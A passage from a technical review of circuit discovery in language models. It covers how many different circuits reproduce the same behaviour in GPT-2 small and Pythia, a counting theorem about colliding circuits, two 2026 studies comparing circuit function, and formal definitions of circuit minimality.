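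Repeating the search 20 times on the name task produced circuits with only 11 connections in common, out of 7,382 that appeared in at least one. The penalty wasn't the main reason, since 20 runs without it, from different random starting points, had only 20 connections in common out of 6,560. Pythia-160M showed the same pattern, although its circuits for the name task averaged only 80% accuracy.

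The test was lenient, which probably increased the variety. A circuit only had to rank the correct name above the other name in the sentence. With another search method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of circuits had an IoU of 6.4% when the training objective covered only the task. Requiring the circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word raised the lowest IoU to 34%, so the circuits were more alike but still far from identical.

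It is also unclear whether the circuits use different components or just connect the same ones differently. Circuits A and B have a component IoU (intersection over union) of 64%, but each uses about 70% of all components, and two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 54%.

Circuits that differ this much could still share a small essential core. To look for one, the researchers intersected independently discovered circuits until 11 connections remained. These connections still gave over 90% accuracy. The researchers searched this core exhaustively, which requires at most 2¹¹ = 2,048 checks, and found a chain of three connections with 86.7% accuracy. The chain runs from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output.

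Deleting any one of the chain's three links from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%. A search that excluded all three links found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though it did find sparse circuits that worked on each of the two name orders separately. Whether the chain is essential therefore depends on whether the two orders count as one task.

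### A counting argument for colliding circuits

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also presents a theorem to explain why such pairs exist. It makes three assumptions:

- Each component adds its output to a running total, and removing a connection deletes one term from that total.
- A circuit's effect on the logits is approximately the sum of fixed contributions from its connections.
- On every prompt, the full model's highest logit exceeds the next highest by at least γ, and running a circuit alone changes no logit by more than δ, where δ < γ/2.

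A language model has one logit for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and its answer is the token with the highest logit. Under the third assumption, the gap between the top two logits can shrink by at most 2δ, which is less than γ, so the answer stays the same.

The rest of the proof is about sums. Suppose the task involves D numbers in total, one for each logit on each prompt. Each connection contributes a list of D numbers, none larger than B in absolute value, and a circuit with s connections adds up s such lists. Each total must lie between −sB and sB. Dividing that range into cells of width δ gives at most ⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1 cells for each number. If the network has E connections and

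$$\binom{E}{s}>\left(\left\lceil\frac{2sB}{\delta}\right\rceil+1\right)^{D}$$

then there are more circuits of size s than combinations of cells. At least two circuits must fall in the same combination, which makes their outputs nearly equal. Since only a limited number of circuits can overlap heavily with any given one, a sufficiently crowded combination must also contain two with little overlap.

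This argument shows that two circuits resemble each other, but not that either resembles the full model. Two broken circuits can resemble each other as easily as two working ones. The circuits are guaranteed to work only because the third assumption already places their logits close to the full model's, so the theorem assumes much of what a sceptic would want it to prove.

The inequality is also hard to satisfy. The proof uses a simplified graph with one removable connection per attention head or MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 connections. This graph has at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. With 100 cells per number, the inequality can hold only if D is at most 22, but a single prompt has about 50,000 logits. Even the detailed graph, with circuits of 1,000 connections, limits D to less than 1,000. The inequality is sufficient but not necessary, so low-overlap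 circuits can exist even when it fails. The pairs found by search are the best evidence that they do exist.

### Whether different circuits do the same job

Two accurate circuits that overlap little may still compute the answer in the same way. Two studies from 2026 compared how such circuits behave, and their results appear to conflict.

*Explanation Multiplicity* varied the analysis while keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the name task fixed. It crossed seven choices: the discovery objective, the kind of ablation, the source of the replacement activations, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. The median IoU between pairs of circuits was 4%.

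A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement for a regulator about where the behaviour occurs and how widely it is spread. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour occurs in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28%, was that it occurs in the late layers. Part of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When the statements mentioned only the layers and the compared circuits were the same size, the disagreement rate fell to 27%.

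The study also compared the circuits' answers on individual examples. It used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed fraction of examples that two circuits both get right or both get wrong, and p_e is the fraction expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but kappa was only 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got wrong was almost no help in predicting another's mistakes.

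In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the analysis nearly constant and varied the inputs. In their main task, the model had to copy a word. It read a sequence of random words, then the first five again, and had to predict the word that originally followed them. The words came from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions on each of five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

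Circuits from different bands had an average IoU of 76% in the smallest model and 37% in the largest. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band overlapped by only one to three percentage points more. Still, someone comparing only the circuits' structure might conclude that models handle rare and common words differently.

To test this, Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. Specialised additions should mainly help on that band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. The gain on the other bands was thus 97% of the gain on their own band, and in the other models it was between 81% and 96%. The added connections therefore helped with copying in general and not with one kind of word. The researchers also tried setting removed connections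 to zero instead of giving them values from an altered prompt. The gap between the two gains was then at most 1.2 percentage points in every model, although the three largest models could barely do the task.

A control experiment showed that the method can detect real specialisation. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had an intersection over union (IoU) of 21%, and connections found for one rule did not help with the other.

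The added connections also seem to substitute for one another in completing the shared core. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. Adding those that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap, but adding connections from a single band also closed most of it.

In another test, they replaced the model's entire internal state at the final word with its state from a prompt in another band. The output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model, but the best results came from late layers, where the answer may already be present. The test therefore shows that the model stores answers in a common format, but not that it computes them the same way.

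The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they define interchangeable circuits differently. Makou and colleagues compare average accuracy across conditions, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* compares answers to individual examples. These measures can give different results because two circuits can both be right 90% of the time but make entirely different mistakes.

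Makou and colleagues also report 78% to 93% agreement on individual examples in the four larger models. Accuracy alone could explain why these figures are much higher than 60%. Their circuits were right on about 88% of examples in the largest model and 96% in the most accurate one. If their mistakes were unrelated, two circuits would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples in the largest model and 92% in the most accurate. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, agreement likewise rose from 52% to 92% as circuits grew, while kappa never exceeded 0.047. The two studies' results are compatible on this measure.

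The circuits also differed in quality. A third of those in *Explanation Multiplicity* had ten connections, and the lowest accuracy was 51%, about the same as guessing between two names. The paper's search methods score each connection separately, so they can select connections that don't form a working path. When Makou and colleagues tried such a method at the same circuit sizes as ACDC, its circuits recovered at most 15% of the full model's accuracy for the larger models. Much of the variety in *Explanation Multiplicity* therefore comes from circuits that would have failed the zero-error test in the XOR searches.

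Neither study establishes how many mechanisms a model contains. Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations: an unstable search, several small circuits that work equally well, and a model with several independent pathways. Their results directly support the first two but are only consistent with the third. Similarly, the nearly separate circuits in GPT-2 small differ in location, but nobody has shown that they use different algorithms.

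### Proving that a circuit is minimal

A search can also prove something about the circuit it returns, without listing the alternatives. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* defines four kinds of minimality and illustrates them with a small Boolean network. Its six nodes compute

$$v_1=x_2,\quad v_2=v_3=x_1,\quad v_4=v_5=x_1\oplus x_2,\quad v_6=x_2\oplus x_2=0$$

where ⊕ means XOR. The output is the XOR of all six nodes. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. This network is small enough to check all 64 subsets of nodes, and 16 of them reproduce the output.

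| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Circuits that qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the nodes breaks the circuit | all six nodes | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | v₁ to v₅ | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | v₂ and v₄ | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer nodes | v₁ | 1 |

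Greedy search, which prunes one node at a time, fails here because the nodes cancel in pairs, as in the earlier pruning example. Whatever order it tries them in, it can remove only v₆, so it stops with five nodes, although v₁ alone is enough.

Greedy search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. The Boolean network violates this condition, since v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together compute x₁ ⊕ x₂. GPT-2 small appears to violate it too. Without the three-connection chain, the rest of the model scored 31% on an equal mix of the two name orders, so it scored at most 31% on at least one of them. Yet sparse circuits without the chain worked on each order. So for at least one order, adding all the other connections except the chain must break a working circuit.

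*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies conditions that guarantee monotonicity. The circuit must be faithful across a whole range of inputs and for every replacement activation those inputs can produce. Any mixture of activations from different inputs must also be a reachable state. The three-neuron XOR network from *Paper Spotlight* fails the last condition because only four of its eight combinations of hidden values are reachable.

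With a monotonic test, researchers can also look for blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes every circuit fail, so every working circuit includes at least one of its members. The smallest group that overlaps every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. Even some of the blocking sets give a lower bound on that circuit's size. If a known circuit is as small as the bound, no smaller one exists. Some circuits in the paper's experiments on image classifiers matched the bound.

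Such a proof establishes the smallest circuit size but doesn't show that only one circuit has that size. In the two-pathway example, where A and B both copy the input and the output is A OR B, the only blocking set is {A, B} when excluded nodes are fixed at 0. {A} and {B} each overlap this set, so both are smallest circuits. A complete list of minimal blocking sets would reveal such ties, because it determines every subset-minimal circuit. But that list can be too long to compute, and the experiments considered only blocking sets of up to three components.

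Proofs cover every input in a continuous region, which the XOR enumerations did not. For an MNIST classifier, the provable search took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with a third of a second for a search that tested sampled inputs. Its circuits averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6. All of them stayed faithful throughout the region, but only 19% of the circuits from the sampling search did. Across the four image datasets, the sampling search's share ranged from 9.5% to 46.5%. Circuits in a complete list can also be unfaithful on untested inputs if they were tested only on a finite set.
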